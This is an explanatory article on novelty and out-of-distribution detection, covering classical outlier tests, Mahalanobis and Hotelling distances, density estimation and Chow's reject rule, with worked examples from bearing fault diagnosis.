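# Novelty detection from classical statistics to neural networks

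## The problem of an input unlike the training data

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input differs from the data used to train a model, when few or no examples of the difference are available. Engineers use it to monitor machinery for new faults, banks use it to look for fraud, and network administrators use it to look for intrusions. The task also arises for any neural network that classifies inputs, because the network assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them applies.

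One example comes from a test rig at Case Western Reserve University, where a two-horsepower motor turns a shaft in two bearings and sensors record the vibration. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) cut these recordings into bursts of 512 readings, with each burst lasting about 43 milliseconds. They trained networks to sort the bursts into six bearing conditions: healthy, damage to the balls, damage to the inner ring, and damage at each of three places on the outer ring.

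Suppose the engineers had never recorded a damaged ball. The network then has five outputs, one for each remaining condition. For any burst, it produces five numbers that add up to one, and the largest decides the label. When a ball cracks, the bursts differ from everything in the training data, but the network still gives them one of the five labels. The label may be the wrong fault, in which case a mechanic at least opens the machine, or it may be "healthy", which Jalayer and colleagues consider possibly even worse.

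### Training data and the same-distribution assumption

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the correct labels on a set of examples called the training set. People usually trust the trained network on new inputs because they assume that every example, past or future, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution over inputs and labels. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler et al., 2025) states this assumption in its standard form. Inputs from this distribution are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), the term used in most current work on novelty detection with neural networks.

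A network can fit its training set too closely, so engineers hold out some examples. They use one portion, the validation set, to choose between versions of the network, and another, the test set, for a single final measurement. (In engineering more widely, "validation" means gathering evidence that a finished system will perform acceptably in its intended use. The word has that wider sense here except where a held-out set is mentioned.) If the same-distribution assumption holds, the test score is an unbiased estimate of the network's average error on future inputs.

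That average weights the error at each input x by p(x), the density with which the distribution produces inputs like x, so error where p(x) is zero does not affect it. Two networks that agree on every input resembling the training data and disagree on everything else will have identical test scores, however large the test set. One might do very well on a cracked ball and the other very badly, and nobody could tell from the scores.

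Research on bearing faults gives some idea of how much a good test score can overstate accuracy on unfamiliar bearings. Vieira and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60% when the researchers separated training and test recordings more strictly. But two of the studies divided the data by fault size, which does not necessarily keep each bearing on one side of the split. A stricter division also leaves fewer bearings to train on, which could itself lower accuracy. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test recordings. Performance still dropped on bearings absent from the training set.

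A change of machine can reduce accuracy even more. In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on the Case Western recordings and tested them on recordings from Southeast University, then did the reverse. Both sets of recordings contained the same four bearing conditions, so the correct label was always among the networks' options. Accuracy was between 24% and 36%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

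A network can still label an unfamiliar input correctly, and some networks will do so for some new bearings. A novelty detector checks only whether an input resembles those used to measure the network's performance. If it does not, the test score is no evidence of whether the network will label that input correctly.

### Input density and posterior probability

The quantity p(x) is the input density, the probability density of inputs regardless of their class. A classifier's outputs approximate something else, the posterior probability P(class | x), which is the probability of a class given the input. Bayes' rule connects them. With two classes, healthy and worn, it reads

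P(worn | x) = p(x | worn) P(worn) / p(x),

where p(x | worn) is the density of the reading x among worn bearings, P(worn) is the share of worn bearings overall, and

p(x) = p(x | healthy) P(healthy) + p(x | worn) P(worn).

Suppose 80% of bearings are healthy and 20% are worn, and we have two invented readings, A and B. Reading A is a common kind of reading. At reading B, both class densities are a million times smaller than at reading A.

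| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Density among healthy bearings | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| Density among worn bearings | 0.36 | 0.00000036 |
| Input density p(x) | 0.08 | 0.00000008 |
| P(worn \| x) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For reading A, p(x) is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.08, and the posterior is 0.072 / 0.08 = 0.9. For reading B, every term is smaller by the same factor, so p(x) is smaller too, but dividing by p(x) cancels the factor and the posterior is still 0.9. A perfect classifier, one whose outputs equal the true posterior probabilities, would therefore give both readings the same answer with the same confidence.

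The sum for p(x) has two terms because the engineer knows of two conditions. If a third condition, such as a cracked shaft, accounts for one reading in a thousand and has a density of 0.1 at both A and B, it adds a term of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The probability of a cracked shaft is then about one in 800 at A, where the original two terms sum to 0.08, but above 99.9% at B, where they sum to 0.00000008. The posterior of 0.9 for "worn" was therefore conditional on the bearing being either healthy or worn.

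Nobody has those two figures for a fault that has never occurred. But the conclusion about reading B holds for a wide range of guesses, because a crack would still be the more likely explanation even if cracks were a hundred times rarer. Low input density can therefore serve as a warning, an idea that Christopher Bishop applied to neural networks in 1994.

### Cleaning a sample and judging a new input

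Authors often use "outlier" and "novelty" interchangeably, and many methods serve for both, but the analyst assumes different things about the data in each task. An outlier is an observation that appears inconsistent with the rest of its data set. Suppose an analyst has collected a thousand vibration readings and suspects that a loose sensor spoiled thirty of them. This is an outlier problem, and the analyst has to find the bad readings even though they have already distorted the average and the spread. In novelty detection, the analyst treats all thousand readings as normal and wants to know whether the next reading is consistent with them.

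*Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, makes the same distinction and adds a practical consequence. The library's outlier methods look for sparse regions of a contaminated sample. If the thirty spoiled readings all lie close together, they form a dense region and can pass for normal operation. Novel inputs can form a tight cluster and still count as novel, provided that the cluster lies where the training data are sparse. Users of scikit-learn must choose between an outlier mode and a novelty mode for the local outlier factor, a method that compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The novelty mode gives wrong results on the training points themselves.

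A clean training set is still an assumption, and it may be hard to check in a working factory. If a sensor was loose for an hour while engineers were recording "normal" data, the model will treat the readings from that hour as normal, and similar readings will later pass without an alarm.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most methods for either task give each input a novelty score, which is higher for stranger inputs, and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. One such score is the negative logarithm of the density p(x), which is high where the density is low.

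For example, a detector might give ten readings scores from 1 to 10. The five normal readings score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the five novel ones score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. No threshold separates the groups completely, because one normal reading scores as high as 8 and one novel reading as low as 4. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of novel inputs that it flags.

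| Flag scores above | Normal readings flagged | Novel readings flagged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | none | 9, 10 | 0% | 40% |
| 5.5 | 8 | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 20% | 80% |
| 3.5 | 5, 8 | all five | 40% | 100% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The toy example has 25 pairs of one novel and one normal reading. The novel reading with score 4 outranks three normal readings, those with scores 6 and 7 outrank four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 outrank all five. The novel reading therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect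 separation gives 1.

The AUROC requires no choice of threshold and, as Vieira and colleagues note, does not depend on how common the two kinds of input are. This makes it convenient for comparing methods but less helpful for running a monitor, where the operator must pick a threshold and the rarity of novel inputs matters a great deal.

Jalayer and colleagues left out each of the six bearing conditions in turn, trained on the other five, and obtained several predictions for every test burst. They scored each burst by the entropy of its averaged predictions, which is near zero when one label has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over several labels. The best method averaged the predictions of four networks of two different designs. It flagged a burst if its score exceeded the upper quartile of the scores on held-out bursts from known conditions by more than one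 and a half times the distance between the quartiles. On average over the six rounds, this method flagged 97.5% of the bursts from the missing condition and 10.3% of the bursts from known ones.

A higher threshold lowered the detection rate to 89.1% and the false alarm rate to 1.8%. But this threshold was chosen to maximise performance on held-out data that already included the missing condition, and an engineer waiting for an unknown fault has no such data. Even a 1.8% false alarm rate is high when novelties are rare. In the experiment, known bursts outnumbered unseen ones by five to one. On a machine where one burst in a thousand is of a new kind, the same rates would mean about twenty false alarms for every correct one.

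The false-alarm rates are probably too optimistic as well. Successive bursts share 312 of their 512 readings and were divided at random between training and testing, so many test bursts partly repeat training bursts. An earlier review cited by Vieira and colleagues found that 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data were open to bias because they had similar recordings in both the training and test sets.

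### Why ordinary classification is easier

A classifier that separates healthy bearings from worn ones has examples of both, so there are data on both sides of the boundary between the classes. Tax and Duin (2001) describe the case where one class has almost no measurements, which leaves data on only one side. Their example is a machine whose readings are easy to collect during normal operation but which a fault might destroy. A classifier built from the normal class alone is called a one-class classifier, and its designer has to decide how far beyond the outermost normal readings to place the boundary.

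A tighter boundary produces more false alarms, while a wider one misses more faults. A designer can estimate the false-alarm rate by counting how many held-out normal readings fall outside the boundary, and can move the boundary until, say, 5% do. But estimating the detection rate requires novel examples, or an assumption about where they will lie.

Tax's doctoral thesis at Delft, *One-class classification* (2001), illustrates the difference with apples and pears plotted by two measurements. An ordinary classifier draws a line between the two kinds of fruit. One odd apple lies far from the rest, on the pear side of the line, so the classifier labels it a pear. A closed boundary around all the usual fruit leaves the odd apple outside. Ideally, it also excludes everything else that is neither a normal apple nor a normal pear, and Tax mentions other types of fruit, rotten fruit and dirt. Adding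 a third class called "other" to the ordinary classifier would not solve the problem unless its examples covered everything that might turn up, since examples of oranges and gravel would provide evidence only about oranges and gravel.

Researchers usually work around the shortage by treating a known class as unknown. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) does this for ultrasonic metal welding, using a damaged tool as the unknown fault. The monitor flags any reading that falls outside the limits for every known condition, set at three standard deviations on a few summary measurements. It flagged every reading from the damaged tool and correctly classified 94% of the readings from known conditions.

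A perfect detection rate on one condition left out of training is weak evidence that a method will detect the next fault. In the bearing experiment of Jalayer and colleagues, one type of network drew new weights from a learned distribution for each of ten predictions. On the same rig, with the stricter of the two threshold rules, its detection rate was 98% when the condition left out was damage to the inner ring and 41% when it was the healthy state. Some faults may also leave the measured quantities unchanged. A crack that does not affect the vibration produces measurements of ordinary density, so no score computed from the vibration can flag it.

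## Outlier tests and distances from a mean, 1850s–1970s

Nineteenth-century astronomers measured the same quantity many times and averaged the results so that small random errors would largely cancel. But misreading a dial can produce an error too large for the others to cancel. An observer who drops suspicious readings by eye may also drop good ones that disagree with what he expected. Astronomers therefore wanted a rule that would give the same result no matter who applied it to the readings.

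The rules they devised measure how far a reading lies from the mean in units of the standard deviation, s. To get s, an observer squares each reading's distance from the mean, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of readings, and takes the square root.

### The criteria of Peirce and Chauvenet

The American mathematician and astronomer Benjamin Peirce published his criterion for rejecting doubtful readings in 1852. Ross (2003), in *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data*, quotes its principle. An observer should reject the doubtful readings if the probability of the whole set of deviations with them included is less than the probability of the deviations without them multiplied by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal observations.

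The calculation was laborious, and Benjamin Gould published tables for it in 1855. A modern version gives the largest allowable deviation for each combination of sample size and number of doubtful readings. Ross applies it to ten pressure readings of 89.0, 90.0, 98.1, 99.0, 100.2, 101.2, 101.5, 102.0, 102.0 and 103.0 kilopascals. Their mean is 98.6 and their standard deviation is 5.02. With one doubtful reading, the limit is 1.878 standard deviations, or 9.43, which excludes 89.0 because it is 9.6 below the mean. With two doubtful readings, the limit falls to 7.88, which also excludes 90.0. With three, it is 6.93, and none of the remaining readings is that far from the mean.

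William Chauvenet's rule of 1863 is simpler. An observer may reject a reading if a deviation that large has a probability below 1/(2n), where n is the number of readings. At that probability, n good readings would include, on average, less than half a reading that far from the mean. For ten readings the cutoff probability is 5% and the limit is 1.96 standard deviations, or 9.84, so the observer keeps both low pressures. The average is then 98.6, compared with 100.9 under Peirce's criterion.

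Ross recommends Peirce's criterion, partly because Chauvenet's factor of one half is arbitrary. The example can't show which rule is better, since nobody knows whether the two low readings were faulty. Both rules also discard a lot of good data. If the true standard deviation is known, each good reading in a sample of ten has a 5% chance of exceeding Chauvenet's limit, so about 40% of samples with only good readings will lose at least one. Peirce's first limit is lower, so it rejects good readings even more often.

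George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, opposed the criterion in a letter of 1856, and Joseph Winlock wrote a detailed reply the same year, according to the bibliography *Miscellaneous Investigations 1851-1865*. One general objection to such rules is that large deviations sometimes occur by chance, and removing them makes the measurements look more precise than they are. In the pressure example, rejecting two readings cuts s from 5.02 to 1.66. If the pressure really dropped to 90 now and then, the smaller figure is misleading.

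### Grubbs's test and the size of the sample

Most of the early criteria also had a technical flaw. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, pointed out that the criteria assumed a known standard deviation, while experimenters usually had to calculate it from the sample they were testing. This made the stated probabilities inaccurate. William Thompson had published a criterion in 1935 that accounted for this, and in 1950 the American statistician Frank Grubbs, in *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations*, derived the exact distribution of the most extreme reading in a sample.

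In its usual modern form, Grubbs's test uses the statistic

G = max |x − mean| / s,

which is the distance of the most extreme reading from the mean, in standard deviations. The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is that all the readings come from one normal (Gaussian) population. Under that hypothesis the distribution of G depends only on n, so a statistician can tabulate the value that G will exceed in, say, 5% of clean samples.

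A worked case appears in a later guide by Grubbs (1974), *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*. Ten pieces of copper wire broke at 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572, 572, 578, 584 and 596 pounds. The mean is 575.2 and s is 8.70, so for the highest reading

G = (596 − 575.2) / 8.70 = 2.39.

The 5% limit is 2.176 for an experimenter interested only in high readings and 2.290 for one who would have been equally suspicious of a low reading. The test statistic for the reading of 596 exceeds both limits but falls just short of the one-sided 1% limit, 2.410. A quicker test based on the gaps between readings does not flag 596 at the 5% level. Grubbs preferred the result of his own test for a single outlier and concluded that someone should investigate the reading.

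The limit has to depend on n because a larger sample gives chance more opportunities to produce an extreme reading. Pearson and Chandra Sekar considered an observer who accepts a 1% risk of rejecting each good reading. On average he will wrongly discard one reading in every ten samples of 10, one in every sample of 100, and ten in every sample of 1,000. To keep the risk for the whole sample at 5%, the limit must rise. (Extreme value theory, which engineers later used to set novelty thresholds, deals with the largest of many readings in general.)

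| Readings in the sample | 5% limit on G | Largest possible G |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.715 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 2.290 | 2.85 |
| 20 | 2.709 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 3.128 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 3.383 | 9.90 |

The last column is (n − 1)/√n, the maximum distance of any reading from the mean, in units of s. The distance is limited because an extreme reading also inflates s. In a sample of ten, no reading can lie three standard deviations from the mean, so a "three sigma" rule would never flag anything.

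The 5% risk applies to one use of the test. Suppose the experimenter discards the wire reading of 596 and tests again. The standard deviation of the other nine readings is 5.01, so 584 now has a G of 2.217, just above the limit of 2.215 for nine readings. Without 584, s falls to 2.98 and 578 fails as well. The process stops there, with three of the ten readings gone and s down to 1.51. Grubbs did not repeat the test, and judged that only 596 needed testing. Breaking strength quite possibly has a longer tail on the high side than a normal distribution does, in which case the repeated test has removed real variation in the wire.

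A significant result therefore gives the experimenter a reason to look for a cause, but the test cannot identify that cause. Grubbs advised discarding a reading when there was a known fault in the procedure, even if the reading agreed with the others, and preferred not to discard readings on statistical grounds alone. In 1960 the statistician F. J. Anscombe distinguished errors in using a measuring instrument from what he called execution errors, such as including the height of a person who does not belong to the population under study. That height may be accurate, and it is close to what later authors would call a novel input. Grubbs's test would give it the same score as a recording error that produced the same number.

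### How two outliers can hide each other

Grubbs's guide also lists the distances, in yards, that eight projectiles travelled from a gun fired at a constant elevation with the same charge: 4420, 4549, 4730, 4765, 4782, 4803, 4833 and 4838. The two shortest shots had yawed excessively in flight. The mean of all eight distances is 4715 and s is 150.5, so the shortest shot has a G of 1.96. This is below 2.032, the limit for the lowest of eight readings, so the test finds no outlier.

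Each short shot hides the other because it lowers the mean and increases s. Statisticians call this masking. If the experimenter leaves out either shot, the test flags the other at the 5% level. Repeating the test to remove one reading at a time does not help here, because the first test flags nothing.

To address this, Grubbs devised a test for two low readings together. The experimenter adds up the squared deviations from the mean with and without the suspect pair, then divides the total without the pair by the total with it. Here the ratio is 8,590.8 / 158,592 = 0.054, so two of the eight shots account for almost 95% of the squared variation. In a sample without outliers, the ratio would fall below 0.075 only 1% of the time, so the test flags both shots.

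Pearson and Chandra Sekar had described the difficulty in 1936, when they examined Thompson's criterion. They drew five small samples, each with one or more obvious outliers, and set the criterion to wrongly reject an average of one reading per ten samples. It found the outlier in the sample that had only one and missed all the others. They also showed that, at this error rate, the criterion can reject at most one reading from a sample of ten or fewer, and at most two from a sample of 11 to 21.

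The pair test works because the experimenter has guessed the right pattern. It would be unsuitable if one reading were too high and another too low. Pearson and Chandra Sekar compared the statistician to a carpenter who must take a single tool to an unknown job, since a general test will be less sensitive than the right special one, and the wrong special one will be useless. They also thought it unsafe to look at the data before choosing the test, because a search will find some feature that looks exceptional in almost any sample.

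A careful analyst can get conflicting answers from different outlier tests. Grubbs reworked a famous set of 15 residuals from 1846 measurements of Venus, which Peirce had also used. The lowest value, −1.40, and the highest, 1.01, both looked suspicious. Testing one value at a time rejects −1.40 and keeps 1.01, but Gary Tietjen and Roger Moore's test for two outliers on either side rejects both. Grubbs leaned towards the joint test because its false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, while two separate tests at 5% could have a combined rate of nearly 10%.

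By 1978 there were enough of these tests, covering many distributions and patterns of contamination, to fill a textbook, Vic Barnett and Toby Lewis's *Outliers in Statistical Data*. Their definition of an outlier is essentially the one given earlier, and the word "appears" in it leaves open whether anything is wrong with the observation.

Masking is much less of a problem when the spread is estimated from other data. In another of Grubbs's examples, twelve laboratories each measured the strength of a chemical solution three times. The differences between repeat readings within each laboratory gave an estimate of measurement error that did not depend on how much the laboratories disagreed. On that scale, Laboratory 10 was 20.9 standard deviations below the overall average. With Laboratory 10 left out, Laboratory 12 was significantly high, and the other ten showed no significant differences.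 Novelty detectors are designed to gain the same advantage by estimating the mean and spread from normal data before the new reading arrives.

### Distance when variables are correlated

An engineer who checks each of a machine's sensors separately can miss a fault that disturbs the relation between them. Suppose two vibration sensors on the same shaft normally rise and fall together. Each has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.9. The readings (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both two standard deviations from the mean on each sensor, and both are the same ordinary distance from the joint mean, about 2.83. The first is fairly unusual but fits the pattern, while the second breaks it.

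The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis gave a distance that separates them in *On the generalised distance in statistics* (1936). He wanted to compare groups of people by several body measurements at once, but the same formula gives the distance of a single reading x from a mean μ:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variables' variances and of how each pair varies together. With only one variable, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For the two sensors the formula becomes

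D² = (x₁² − 2 × 0.9 × x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − 0.9²).

D² is 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2, for (2, 2) and 15.2 / 0.19, or 80, for (2, −2). If the normal readings are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each variable, and 99% of normal readings have a D² below 9.2. An engineer using that limit would flag only (2, −2). About 12% of normal readings have a D² at least as large as that of (2, 2).

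The sum and difference of the two readings show why. The sum has a variance of 3.8, so (2, 2), with a sum of 4, is about two standard deviations from zero. The difference has a variance of only 0.2, so (2, −2), with a difference of 4, is almost nine standard deviations from zero. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which normal data vary little, so even a small departure in those directions can produce a large distance. Researchers have since used the same score on the internal features of neural networks.

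For a Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Flagging inputs with a large D is therefore the same as flagging inputs with a low density p(x).

### Hotelling's T² in quality control

In practice nobody knows μ and Σ exactly. The American statistician Harold Hotelling had dealt with this in 1931 by extending Student's t to several variables. Student's t is the standard test for a mean when the standard deviation is estimated from the sample. Hotelling's statistic, T², is a squared distance of the same form, with estimates in place of the true mean and covariance. In 1947 he applied it to the quality control of bombsights, whose errors were measured both along and across the aircraft's path.

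An inspector who uses T² first collects readings from a process that is working properly, and estimates the mean and covariance from them. He then calculates T² for each new item and looks for a cause whenever it exceeds the limit. With p variables and n initial readings, the limit for one new reading is

p(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − p)) × F,

where F is the chosen percentage point of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. For two variables and a 1% false-alarm rate, this comes to 21.4 with ten initial readings, 13.3 with twenty and 9.9 with a hundred, and it approaches the chi-square value of 9.2 as n grows. This limit falls with sample size, whereas Grubbs's rises. More initial readings give the inspector better estimates, and he is testing one new item at a time instead of picking out the most extreme member of the sample.

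That makes T² a novelty detector in today's sense, and it needs initial readings that are free of faults. Suppose one in ten of the sensor readings used for the estimates came from a fault centred on (2, −2), with the usual scatter around it. Even with a very large number of readings, the estimated correlation would fall from 0.9 to about 0.4, and the squared distance of (2, −2) from the mean would fall from 80 to 7.9, so the inspector would no longer flag a typical example of the fault.

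The false-alarm rate also depends on the assumption that normal readings follow a single Gaussian distribution. Suppose a machine idles half the time, with readings around 0, and runs the other half, with readings around 10, and that the standard deviation in each state is 1. The overall mean is 5 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.1. A reading of 5 almost never occurs in either state, but its distance from the mean is zero.

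## Estimating a density and refusing to classify, 1950s–1993

A single mean and covariance cannot describe a machine with two normal operating states. In the 1950s, statisticians began to estimate densities without assuming a Gaussian or any other fixed shape. In the same decade, engineers building machines to read printed characters worked out when a classifier should refuse to answer. Their rule rejects inputs that fit two classes about equally well, while a density estimate flags inputs that fit no known class because their density is low. By 1993, pattern recognition researchers were using both methods.

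### Kernel density estimates

The simplest way to estimate a density at x is to take a window from x − h to x + h, find the share of the training readings inside it, and divide by the window's length, 2h. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges used an estimate of this kind in their reports for the US Air Force in 1951 and 1952. The reports went out of print, and Agrawala (1977) later reprinted them in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. In *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function*, Rosenblatt (1956) calculated how accurate the estimate is and then generalised it.

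In the counting version, a training reading has full weight just inside the window and none just outside. Rosenblatt allowed the weight to fall off gradually with distance:

f̂(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training readings, h is the width, and K is the kernel, a bump with an area of one. The formula puts a bump on every reading and averages the bumps. Parzen developed the theory further in *On Estimation of a Probability Density Function and Mode* (1962), and many authors call the method Parzen windows. Bishop applied it to the inputs of neural networks in 1994.

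Suppose the machine with two states has given four readings, 0 and 1 while idling and 9 and 10 while running. With a Gaussian bump of width 1, each reading adds 0.352 at a distance of 0.5, 0.000134 at a distance of 4, and almost nothing at a distance of 5 or more. The density at a reading of 0.5 is (0.352 + 0.352)/4 = 0.176. The density at a reading of 5 is about (0.000134 + 0.000134)/4 = 0.00007, about 2,600 times lower, so a detector would flag it.

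| Width h | Density at 0 | Density at 0.5 | Density at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.000007 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.00007 |
| 4.2 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.036 |

With a width of 0.1, the estimate falls almost to zero between neighbouring training readings. A reading of 0.5 looks over 100,000 times less likely than a reading of 0, so the detector would flag most normal readings it had not seen before. With a width of 10, the bumps merge into one hill peaking at 5, which repeats the mistake of measuring distance from the mean.

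Rosenblatt worked out this trade-off for the counting window. When n is large and h is small, the mean squared error at x is approximately

f(x)/(2nh) + h⁴ f″(x)²/36,

where f is the true density and f″ its second derivative, a measure of how sharply the density curves. The first term is due to chance and grows as the window narrows, because fewer readings fall inside. The second is bias and grows as the window widens, because the count then averages over peaks and valleys. The sum is smallest when h shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so 32 times as much data justifies only half the width. The error itself then falls as n^(−4/5), more slowly than the 1/n that statisticians get when they estimate a mean. Rosenblatt also proved that, under mild conditions, no density estimate can be free of bias for every continuous density.

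### Choosing the width

The best width depends on f and f″, which are unknown. One shortcut is to calculate the width that would be best if the density were Gaussian. Sheather (2004) traces this rule of thumb to work on histograms in the late 1970s and credits Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) with making it popular for kernel estimates. The textbook chapter *Bandwidth selection* gives a version for any number of variables. With one variable and a Gaussian bump, the width is 1.06 s n^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation.

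For the four readings, s is 5.23 and the rule gives a width of 4.2. As the table shows, the estimated density is then slightly higher at 5 than at 0.5. The width is too large because s mostly reflects the gap between the two states. With 1,000 readings from a machine whose states have a standard deviation of 1, the width falls to about 1.4, and the estimated density at 5 is about 40 times lower than at 0. That is enough for a detector to tell the two points apart, although the estimate at 5 is still around 2,000 times too high.

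Another approach, which Habbema, Hermans and van den Broek proposed in 1974 and Duin in 1976, is to choose the width that gives the training readings the highest likelihood. The density at each reading has to come from the other readings only, because otherwise the reading's own bump would make the likelihood increase without limit as the width shrank to zero. For the four readings, this method gives a width of almost exactly 1.

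It is very sensitive to stray readings, though. If a fifth reading is 30, some other bump has to reach it, because a density near zero at even one reading brings the likelihood of the whole set near zero. The best width jumps from 1 to about 13, which fills in the gap at 5. Broniatowski and colleagues showed in *On the relationship between stability of extreme order statistics and convergence of the maximum likelihood kernel density estimate* (1989) that the problem can persist however much data there is. Under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the true density only if the largest and smallest readings become predictable as the sample grows. That is true of a Gaussian but not of an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail. Since the method can fail even on clean data, it is risky for a novelty detector, which depends on the density in the tails.

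### Nearest neighbours and Gaussian mixtures

Any single width is a compromise when readings are dense in some places and sparse in others. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965), in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function*, let the data set the size of the window. The statistician fixes a number k and expands a ball around x until it contains k training readings. The estimate is essentially

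f̂(x) = k / (n V),

where V is the volume of the ball. The estimate converges to the true density wherever that density is positive and continuous, provided that k grows with n, but more slowly.

With one variable, the volume is the length of an interval. For the four machine readings and k = 2, the interval around 0.5 has a length of 1, so the density is 2/(4 × 1) = 0.5. The interval around 5 must run from 1 to 9, so the density there is 2/(4 × 8) = 0.0625, only eight times lower. Farther out, the estimate declines so slowly that the area under it is infinite, so it is not a true density. A detector can still use it, because a threshold depends only on the order of the scores. Ranking inputs by this estimate is the same as ranking them by their distance from the k-th nearest training reading.

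Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates both need the whole training set for every new input. A Gaussian mixture model instead summarises the set as a weighted sum of a few Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. Fitting one is awkward because the readings do not show which Gaussian produced them. In 1977 Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general procedure for such problems.

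The algorithm begins with a guess. For the machine, this might be two equally weighted Gaussians with means of 3 and 7 and standard deviations of 3. In the expectation step, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each reading came from the lower Gaussian, which is 0.902 for the reading of 0, 0.855 for 1, 0.145 for 9 and 0.098 for 10. In the maximisation step, those probabilities become weights in a new average. The lower mean moves from 3 to

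(0.902 × 0 + 0.855 × 1 + 0.145 × 9 + 0.098 × 10) / 2 = 1.57,

and the standard deviations and mixture weights change in the same way. The next two rounds bring the mean to 0.76 and then to 0.50, the average of the two idling readings, while the upper mean settles at 9.50.

No round can lower the likelihood of the training readings, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is the best only among those close to it. It can also fail when one Gaussian centres on a single reading, because the likelihood then grows without limit as that Gaussian narrows. Programmers usually prevent this by setting a minimum spread. The user must also choose the number of Gaussians. The model is compact, since two Gaussians in ten variables take 131 numbers however many readings they were fitted to.

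### The cost of dimension

Most machines have more than one sensor. *Estimation of a multivariate density* (Cacoullos, 1966) extended the kernel estimate to several variables, which requires little more than replacing h in front of the sum with hᵈ, where d is the number of variables. However, the amount of data needed grows quickly with d. If each of ten variables has only two ranges, low and high, there are 1,024 combinations for the data to cover.

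Silverman gave a well-known illustration. He asked how many readings an analyst would need to estimate the height of a standard Gaussian density at its peak, if the mean squared error must be below a tenth of the squared height. With a Gaussian bump, the error as a fraction of the squared height is exactly

(1 − (1 + h²)^(−d/2))² + (1/n) [(h²(h² + 2))^(−d/2) − (1 + h²)^(−d)].

The first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. Using the best h for each d gives these sample sizes:

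| Variables | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

The density is highest at the centre, but in ten dimensions only about one reading in 5,800 lies within one standard deviation of it, compared with 68% in one dimension.

How fast the required sample size grows with the number of variables depends on the assumptions and the measure of error. In the lecture notes *The curse of dimensionality*, a guarantee on the error that takes 100 readings with one variable takes 251 with two, 631 with three, and over 60,000 with eight. Silverman's figures rise about 11,000-fold from one variable to eight. The two sets of figures differ partly because the notes treat certain constant factors as equal in every dimension. In *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, Scott and Wand (1991) objected that people had read too much into such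 calculations, and showed that other measures of error lead to smaller sample sizes.

A novelty detector only needs a density estimate that is reliably lower for novel inputs than for normal ones, so the estimate doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Readings from sensors on one machine also tend to be correlated, so they may vary in far fewer directions than there are sensors. Even so, the figures explain why engineers usually reduced their measurements to a handful of features before estimating a density. They are also one reason later researchers tried to estimate only the boundary of the normal region.

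### Chow's rule for rejecting an input

C. K. Chow worked on character recognition at the Burroughs Corporation, which wanted machines to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn or smudged printing could make one numeral look like another. The machine could pass doubtful cases to a clerk, which cost money, but less than an undetected error. Chow derived the best policy in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and restated it more simply in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

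Let m be the largest of the posterior probabilities for an input. A classifier that picks the most probable class is right with probability m and wrong with probability 1 − m. If a correct answer costs C, an error E and a rejection R, the expected cost of answering is mC + (1 − m)E. Answering is cheaper than rejecting when this is below R, or

m > (E − R) / (E − C).

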